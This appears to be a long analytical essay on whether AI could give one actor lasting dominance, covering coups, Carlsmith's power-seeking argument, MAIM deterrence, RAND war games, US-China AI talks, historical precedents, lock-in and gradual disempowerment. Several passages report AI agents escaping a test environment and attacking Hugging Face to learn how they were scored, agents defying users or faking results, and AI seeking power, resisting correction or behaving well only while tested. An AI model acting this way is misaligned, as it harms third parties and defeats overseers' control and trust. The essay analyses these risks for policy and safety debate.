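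Rival factions are a better protection at present. A plotter in one ministry or company would face rivals whose AI was only a few months behind the plotter's own. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to preserve this balance by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the strongest models among several parties. The protection would weaken if one project got far ahead or if the government merged the leading projects.

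The plotters' AI could also fail. Plotters can't rehearse a coup under real conditions, and current models sometimes don't report an obstacle that is blocking their work. A general can explain to a hesitant colonel why an order matters, but he may not know why a thousand drones have stopped responding.

These obstacles seem large for now. AI has mostly changed how much work each soldier or official can do, and armies still need people in nearly every role. In Ukraine, for example, operators choose the targets for most drones. The number of people who could stop an order by refusing it would therefore be a better measure of coup risk than the quality of the best model.

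A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people who attempt such a coup would have to trust their AI to seize power for them. They couldn't easily use other people to control it, so an AI with different aims could take the power for itself.

### The AI system itself

Such a system might never need to revolt to gain power, because companies and armies would give it much of what it needed in the course of ordinary work. An AI that runs a company's servers has access to computing power, one that manages its money can make payments, and one that plans a military campaign can influence where the forces go.

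The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. It argues that money, computing and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any objective. A system whose objective differs even slightly from its owner's could therefore have a reason to acquire them and to resist correction.

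Carlsmith gave a probability for each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look good enough to use. | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, with very damaging results. | 65% |
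| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are one person's judgments, and the total is very sensitive to them. Someone who agreed with everything else but put the third step at 80% would get about 11%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice an AI system misbehaving in time to stop it. If a system misbehaves in small ways, its developers have a chance to retrain it or switch it off, and other AI systems can help monitor it. A more capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it, though it would have to do so while people tested it for exactly that.

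### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

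Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR concluded that the agents were trying to find a way past the evaluation. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how its scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

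The attack was serious, but the agents were only trying to get a result on the test in front of them. An AI seeking power would probably look for things that stay useful after a test ends, such as money, lasting access to computers or a way to survive a shutdown. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI did not have full control over its agents, but much weaker evidence that any of them were seeking power.

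The Hugging Face attack makes part of Carlsmith's argument more believable. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being asked to, because it helped them with something else, and they cooperated on a large scale. Agents with a bigger goal might use the same methods for longer. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The idea that it might be the last is speculative. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*), which suggests that developers will get more warnings, although they may not act on them.

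Tighter security would help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say it won't be enough on its own as agents become more capable. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The same access could help an auditor find a loyalty that somebody had deliberately trained into a model. From the outside, a model that secretly serves its maker might look much like one that pursues its own aim.

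## How rivals respond to an expected advantage

A rival government knows even less than an outside auditor about a leading laboratory's best model, but it may still have to decide whether to let the laboratory carry on. The argument for lasting dominance assumes that it will, or that it will act too late. This is premise 4 (rivals do not stop the leader), and a rival has several ways to prove it wrong:

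| Response | What the rival needs to know | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch up | Which research methods work | Chips, engineers and time |
| Copy or steal | Which model is worth having, and how to query it or reach its files | The leader keeps improving |
| Build countermeasures | What the leader will use its AI for | General AI could create threats nobody prepared for |
| Form a coalition | Enough to convince other governments | Members can gain by trading with the leader |
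| Sabotage | Where the work happens and how close it is to success | Backups, repairs and retaliation |
| Attack | The same, and whether copies exist elsewhere | The risk of a wider war |
| Negotiate | Enough to check that the leader keeps its promises | Both sides want to keep secrets |

Catching up is the response that requires the least knowledge of the leader's progress, and China is clearly trying to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China wants to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May that the White House also accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

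Sabotage requires much better information. A state that acts too early may suffer serious consequences for stopping a project that would never have threatened it. If it waits too long, the leader may already have the advantage.

### Waiting or acting early

Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to maintain rough parity. The follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower gains little from attacking, because it can tolerate the results of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower may prefer to act early, even if it expects heavy losses.

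As a rough rule, sabotage pays when

s × d × L > C

where s is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, d is the chance that the leader would otherwise become dominant, L is the follower's loss if that happens, and C is the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation.

Suppose s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20. If the leader has a 10% chance of becoming dominant, the left-hand side is only 5, so sabotage isn't worthwhile. At 80% it is 40, and sabotage is worthwhile. The break-even point is 40%.

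A follower that can't tell which situation it is in might give each a 50% chance. The overall chance of dominance is then 45% and the left-hand side is 22.5, so sabotage has an expected gain of 2.5 (22.5 − 20). The follower would do better if it could wait until it knew which situation it was in. Half the time it would learn that the chance was 80% and gain 20 (40 − 20) from sabotage, and the other half it would do nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 10 on average, four times as much as acting at once.

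This holds only if sabotage will still work later. If the leader is moving its chips into bunkers and the chance of successful sabotage will soon fall to 0.2, the left-hand side will be only 16 even at an 80% chance of dominance, so the follower has to act now or not at all. A leader that protects its data centres could therefore provoke the attack it is trying to prevent, at least until the work is finished.

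Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it will have time to respond to a new development. They also suspect that uncertainty about AI has led governments to do nothing, which may have created a period of "false stability".

Gradual progress can also have abrupt effects. In military planning, for example, an army might reroute its supplies in a way that looks good for the first seven moves and turns out badly on the eighth. An AI that can plan only seven moves ahead will make this mistake, while one that can plan eight will avoid it or lure an opponent into it. A small improvement in planning then makes a large difference, which a rival watching test scores might miss.

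### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat of sabotage might be enough to stop the state leading in AI from seeking dominance. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to the destruction of both. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded.

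Rivals could start by spying, then have an insider quietly corrupt a model's training. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. They considered sabotage easy enough that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the AI superpowers.

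MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the other two as stopping capabilities such as advanced chips from spreading uncontrollably and making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first. The essay calls MAIM "compelling" but objects to limiting AI through threats of war between the great powers, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

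MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state relying on it has to act before any harm has happened, based on a guess about what a research project will become. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see.

That guess may be poor. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary might find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. Supporters of MAIM reply that frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and that states already spy on AI companies. This reply is good for training a very large model but weaker for a new method that runs on ordinary chips, since satellite pictures show buildings and cooling equipment but not what the computers are working on.

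Even with good intelligence, a state would still have to decide which projects cross the line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable uses of AI, and they were especially worried about AI systems that take over AI research. But companies are automating research little by little, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that a project has crossed the line. Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear red lines have often been vague too. However, a vague line works better when a state hopes never to carry out its threat than when it may have to do so early.

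Sabotage could also start a war. One proposal is for states to announce in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of something larger, and to build data centres far from cities. Both measures would help, but the same data centres often serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant only to stop an AI project could do much wider damage. The victim might also have a copy of the model elsewhere, in which case the attacker would have risked a war to delay the project by a few months.

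MAIM seems most believable for spying and quiet interference, which states could attempt anyway. Its harsher threats would be credible mainly if a rival was nearly certain it was about to lose everything. In late 2026, leads are too short and too uncertain for a rival to be that sure.

### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends less on knowing what the other side is doing. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of concentrating on winning the race to AGI or trying to slow it down. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can survive a first strike and retaliate has less reason to strike first,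 and so does its opponent.

A rideout strategy reduces the loss L in the earlier calculation. If good defences cut the loss from 100 to 40, sabotage is no longer worthwhile for a country even when its rival has an 80% chance of becoming dominant (0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16). The strategy also reduces that country's chance of successfully sabotaging American AI, although this could briefly make an early attack more tempting, as in the bunker example.

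Much of the work in a rideout strategy would be useful however capable AI turns out to be. Backup power and secure communications help against ordinary hackers and storms as well as AGI. But if an opponent's AI could invent a new weapon every month, a country might not be able to prepare for all of them. The strategy can't be relied on against superintelligence that arrives suddenly. It is better suited to a gradual arrival, and to the long period when nobody knows whether the arrival will be gradual or sudden.

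### What players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has also tested how people might make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior American officials who must advise the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence first reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

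The players' choices depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many players also wanted more investment and looser energy rules for American laboratories, and they wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, including the company's own.

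In the other scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computer networks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on four runs of the game, found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players wanted faster ways to identify the attacker, more resilient infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. Many noted that most people with the necessary AI expertise work for private companies.

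Ten short games with players acting as American officials show how easily people who receive the same facts can reach opposite conclusions, but they can't predict what a president would do and are even less useful for predicting what China's leaders would do. The second scenario has become more realistic since RAND ran it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that found such an agent in a military network could easily mistake it for a foreign attack.

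### Racing and restraint

The exercises suggest that believing in a first-mover advantage makes people act more aggressively, whether or not the advantage exists. This supports one of the main arguments against racing for dominance. A country that openly tries to become dominant gives its rivals a reason to race too, or to attack before it succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and consider it especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate others.

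The usual reply is that a country that holds back will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. RAND has also applied the dilemma to the AGI race. The first two rows below use Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs. Only the order of these payoffs matters, not their size. The third row subtracts an invented 1.5 for the extra danger a country brings on itself by racing.

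| A country's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, ignoring the danger | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting the danger | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When the danger is included, racing against a country that holds back yields 2.5, while holding back too yields 3. Racing is still the best choice against a country that races. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, so trust and verification matter a great deal.

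Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. They are right that an opponent's behaviour isn't fixed, but a country that held back alone would take a serious risk, because its lead of a few months could disappear before it found out whether its rival would hold back too. Their argument is much stronger for an agreement that both sides can check than for one-sided restraint.

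### Talks between the United States and China

No such agreement exists, but the two governments have begun to talk. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an AI dialogue. Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, where the two countries have similar interests. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks.

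At their Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The channel could stop either side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

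Bessent went further in a November speech and said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Each side could also learn something about the other's progress from talks like these. Former American officials see this as a benefit for Washington, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This knowledge could make both governments less likely to act on exaggerated fears, though either could also use it to find the other's weaknesses.

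On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

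Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this promise appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise would work or be monitored. The promise also wouldn't slow AI development. Bessent said competition would continue and American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

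By early December there was no public sign that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. The leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. China is therefore less likely to accept an agreement that would preserve the American lead, but it also has less reason to risk a war over that lead.

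## How a lasting advantage could change civilisation

An advantage changes civilisation when it changes who makes the important decisions and which values guide institutions, and when later generations can't reverse the result. An agreement that preserved the American lead in AI would mostly settle which country ranks first, and such rankings have often changed without changing much else. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the British kept their parliament, courts and churches, and could still reform them.

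Three earlier advantages met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Advantage | Size of the edge | What it brought | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru, 1519–1572 | Steel, horses and guns, but only hundreds of soldiers at first | Rule over two empires | Wars of independence in the 1810s and 1820s |
| Britain's industrial lead, about 1780–1900 | About 23% of world manufacturing in 1880, with 2–3% of the population | Trade, naval supremacy and a huge empire | Other countries industrialised |
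| American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | The only atomic bombs, but very few of them | A part in Japan's surrender, and perhaps some Soviet caution | The Soviet test of August 1949 |

### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by the end of 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace to a meeting with the emperor, then seized him there. Spain controlled the whole region by 1572.

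In a 2020 post, Kokotajlo argued from these cases that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society without an overwhelming technological edge. He added the case of Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only half of the conquerors' success. He guesses that the other half came from their experience of conquest, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy than opponents who had none. If he is right, an AI could advise one human faction, help it win, and end up as the real ruler without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

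Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and many historians put more weight on disease and local allies than he does. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied to readers that smallpox came only after Cortés had fled Tenochtitlan, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in the Portuguese victories.

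That is a fair answer on disease, but Cortés's local allies are harder to dismiss. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. At least 98% of the army that took the city was local. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war. The Spaniards who wrote them also had reason to exaggerate their own part in it. An AI or its owner would need a similar supply of people willing to fight on its side, or enough machines to do without them. Its rivals would also have their own AI, perhaps a few months behind, unlike the Aztecs, who had never seen a horse before the Spanish arrived.

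Spain's advantage in Mexico ended long ago, but many of its effects are irreversible. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, three centuries after Cortés conquered the Aztecs. Independence changed who governed the country, but it did not bring back the Aztec state or religion, or the millions of people who had died, and most Mexicans today speak Spanish.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain began to mechanise its industry in the late eighteenth century, decades before any other country did on the same scale. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it produced about 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880. Its industrial wealth paid for the world's largest navy and helped it build an empire. In the First Opium War of 1839–1842, steam-powered gunboats helped Britain force China to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to trade.

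Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine, sailed to the United States and built one there. By 1913, according to Bairoch, the United States had 32% of world manufacturing and Britain's share had fallen to 14%.

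Most of Britain's colonies became independent in the twentieth century. Britain's more lasting effect was the industrial way of life, which spread largely because other countries wanted to copy it. They could adapt it to their own laws and religions, so Britain changed civilisation without deciding what form it took elsewhere.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States had what the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls a "shortlived atomic monopoly". It didn't use its bombs to dominate the world, partly because its government was unwilling to kill enormous numbers of people, but also because the country was much weaker than it looked. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 it had fewer than a dozen atomic bomb cores. Planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The country also lacked the teams to assemble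 the few bombs it had. According to someone who was there, President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true figures in 1947.

Delivery was also doubtful, because only a few dozen bombers could carry the weapon and they would have needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet targets. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

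American politics imposed further limits. A 1946 law put atomic weapons under civilian control. That year the government also proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The government kept even the size of the arsenal secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the law's main author, who complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Congress and the public could hardly support a plan for world domination without knowing whether the country had enough bombs to carry it out.

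The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than many had expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

The United States' nuclear monopoly was almost over by the time its factories were producing bombs in quantity. An AI leader that needed thousands of missiles or interceptors could similarly lose much of its lead while it was building them.

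### Why AI might make an advantage last

All three advantages depended on people who could die, leave or change their minds. Spanish governors had successors with their own ambitions. Slater took Britain's machine designs abroad, and scientists on the Manhattan Project passed its secrets to Moscow.

AI might remove this weakness. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve an institution's goals almost perfectly and to pursue them competently for millions of years, or even trillions. Lock-in means that whoever controls a state of affairs can keep it in place for a very long time. The argument has three main parts.

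AI officials need not die or defect. Suppose every new human ruler has a 90% chance of keeping to the predecessor's aims. After ten successions, the chance that the original aims survive is about 35% (0.9^10), and after forty it is about 1.5%. An institution run by copies of one AI system might never need a succession. (The obedience that would make AI useful in a coup would also help to keep the winner in power.)

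The owners of an AI institution could also store its goals as data. If they kept eleven copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of damage per year, and repaired damaged copies every year, the chance of most copies failing in the same year would be below one in two billion. The chance of this happening at least once in a million years would be about 0.04%. Written constitutions last too, but each generation of judges reads them differently. An AI institution could instead restart an old copy of itself and ask whether it approves of what the current system is doing.

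The third part is cheap surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At an illustrative price of one cent per person per day, AI could read and summarise the same population's messages for about $58 million a year. The AI would also keep watching, which the East German state couldn't get its people to do after they had stopped believing in the system.

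### The singleton

A lock-in of the whole world would probably need a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, and a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could too. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that everyone follows because they all penalise anyone who doesn't.

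A decisive strategic advantage is one way to create a singleton, since its holder could stop everyone else from catching up. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel says that values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. But a world republic that could vote for new values every few years would be a singleton without lock-in.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because large political units also break up. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires collapsed.

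### What could still end it

Internal conflict has ended many regimes. Copies of one AI system would start with the same goals, but copies doing different jobs would learn different things and could disagree about what to do. If they serve a person, they will need instructions for when that person dies, and the possible heirs will have strong reason to fight over those instructions. However, conflict among conquerors doesn't always free the people they conquer. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him in Mexico, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru, yet Spain kept both countries.

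A singleton could survive mistakes that would ruin an ordinary state, and everybody would have to live with the results. A badly run state usually falls behind its neighbours, loses people to them, or copies what they do better. Bostrom points out that a singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this would happen to it.

Unforeseen change is a more serious problem for preserved goals. A founder in 1700 who ordered an AI to protect the nation's farmers would have left it no guidance on what to do once tractors had replaced most of them. The old copy could give an opinion only after learning about the modern world, and what it learned might change its judgement. Forbidding any change to an institution's goals may lead it to pursue something its founders would have hated, though letting the goals adapt risks drift.

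Outside competitors ended one of history's most stable governments. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns expelled most foreigners in the 1630s and kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries, but they did not control the ocean around it. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years. A worldwide singleton would face no foreign navy, although Bostrom says a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

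Even if these dangers together pose only a small risk each century, they make the longest lock-ins very unlikely. If the chance that something ends the arrangement is 1% per century, it has a 97% chance of lasting 300 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century. Nobody can test in advance whether the risk is that low. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blog post by someone who takes very long lock-ins seriously, describes his case for them as "pretty hand-wavy".

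Even a 300-year lock-in would be a disaster under bad rulers, and it would require far less capable technology than a longer one. Spain ruled Mexico for about that long without AI.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control of their institutions even if nobody seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people's work. If AI does that work, the second reason disappears.

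Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, so a general strike could stop most of the economy. If wages fell to 5% of output because AI did nearly everything, a strike would do much less damage. A government that taxes AI companies has less need for educated workers to tax, and if its police and soldiers are automated, it has less reason to worry that recruits will refuse orders. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may not understand them well enough to object.

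Each step in handing decisions to AI could look reasonable. A company that insists on human approval of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries for the same reason. Companies can then spend the money they make from automation on lobbying for more automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their work reflects different values from what people would produce alone, important work could move away from human values even though humans still approve it.

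Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich but lose their influence, or they might become unable to afford food and energy because AI systems outbid them. The first outcome could be hard to notice because growth and public services might both be improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

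David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because those states needed them. Britain's extension of the vote in 1918, after a war fought by millions of conscripts, fits this account. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without such a war, so this can't be the whole explanation.

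Kulveit and colleagues also cite states that live off oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway doesn't fit their argument easily, because it has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when the money arrived, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, build and serve in the army, so it tests only part of the argument.

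*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own the companies, chips and land, and their AI systems could invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those heavily and give the money to people. The likely result would be a small group of very powerful owners and officials. Unless AI systems were working against human interests, this group could ask them whether it was about to lose control, and it would be small enough to coordinate a response.

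This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less comforting for people who own little. A tax on AI would protect them only if the government still had a reason to listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose that reason.

People might also resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and for depicting a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they think is coming. Strikes, new laws or a political movement could redirect the process. They would work best early, while workers and soldiers can still disrupt it by refusing to cooperate.

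*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the different problem that the theory depends on how well institutions serve people today. If they already serve many people badly, there is less to lose, but the means of correcting them may also be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

### Whether dominance could do good

The holder of a decisive advantage could also do things that are very hard in a divided world. Bostrom's list includes ending dangerous arms races, avoiding a wasteful race for resources in space, and preventing extreme inequality. The holder might be able to ban nuclear and biological weapons and enforce the ban so that no state could evade it. It could also afford to be generous. If its economy produced six times as much as everyone else's combined, it could double their income by giving them a sixth of its output.

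The United States offers some support for this hope. While it was the only country with atomic weapons, it began the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild. But it did so partly to keep Europe from coming under Soviet control. American leaders also faced elections, a free press and allies whose help they wanted. A holder with no rival and no voters would have none of these reasons to be generous, so the Marshall Plan is weak evidence of how it would behave.

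The case for beneficial dominance must therefore assume a lot about the holder, since everyone would depend on it. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." The holder must want to help people outside its own group, understand what they need, and keep wanting to help even when nobody can punish it for stopping. Its successors must be just as good, or it must find a way to do without them. Ideally it would also give up power if it turned out to be wrong, but the security that lets it prevent war would also let it ignore anyone who told it so.

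Suppose, with invented figures, that a divided world has a 20% chance of a catastrophic war this century and a 50% chance of recovering from one. Its chance of permanent ruin from war is then 10%. Giving control to a single power that could prevent every war would be safer only if the chance that this power turned out to be bad and nobody could remove it was below 10%. Trying to gain that control by force could also start a catastrophic war.

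The odds might be better if many countries created a singleton by agreement before any of them had gained a lasting advantage. Bostrom suggests that this could share the benefits more fairly, since every member would still have bargaining power. A singleton could also have a very narrow job, such as stopping wars, and leave everything else to the societies under it. Its members would have to agree on the limits of that job in advance, because they could not stop it from taking on more once it could defeat all of them together.
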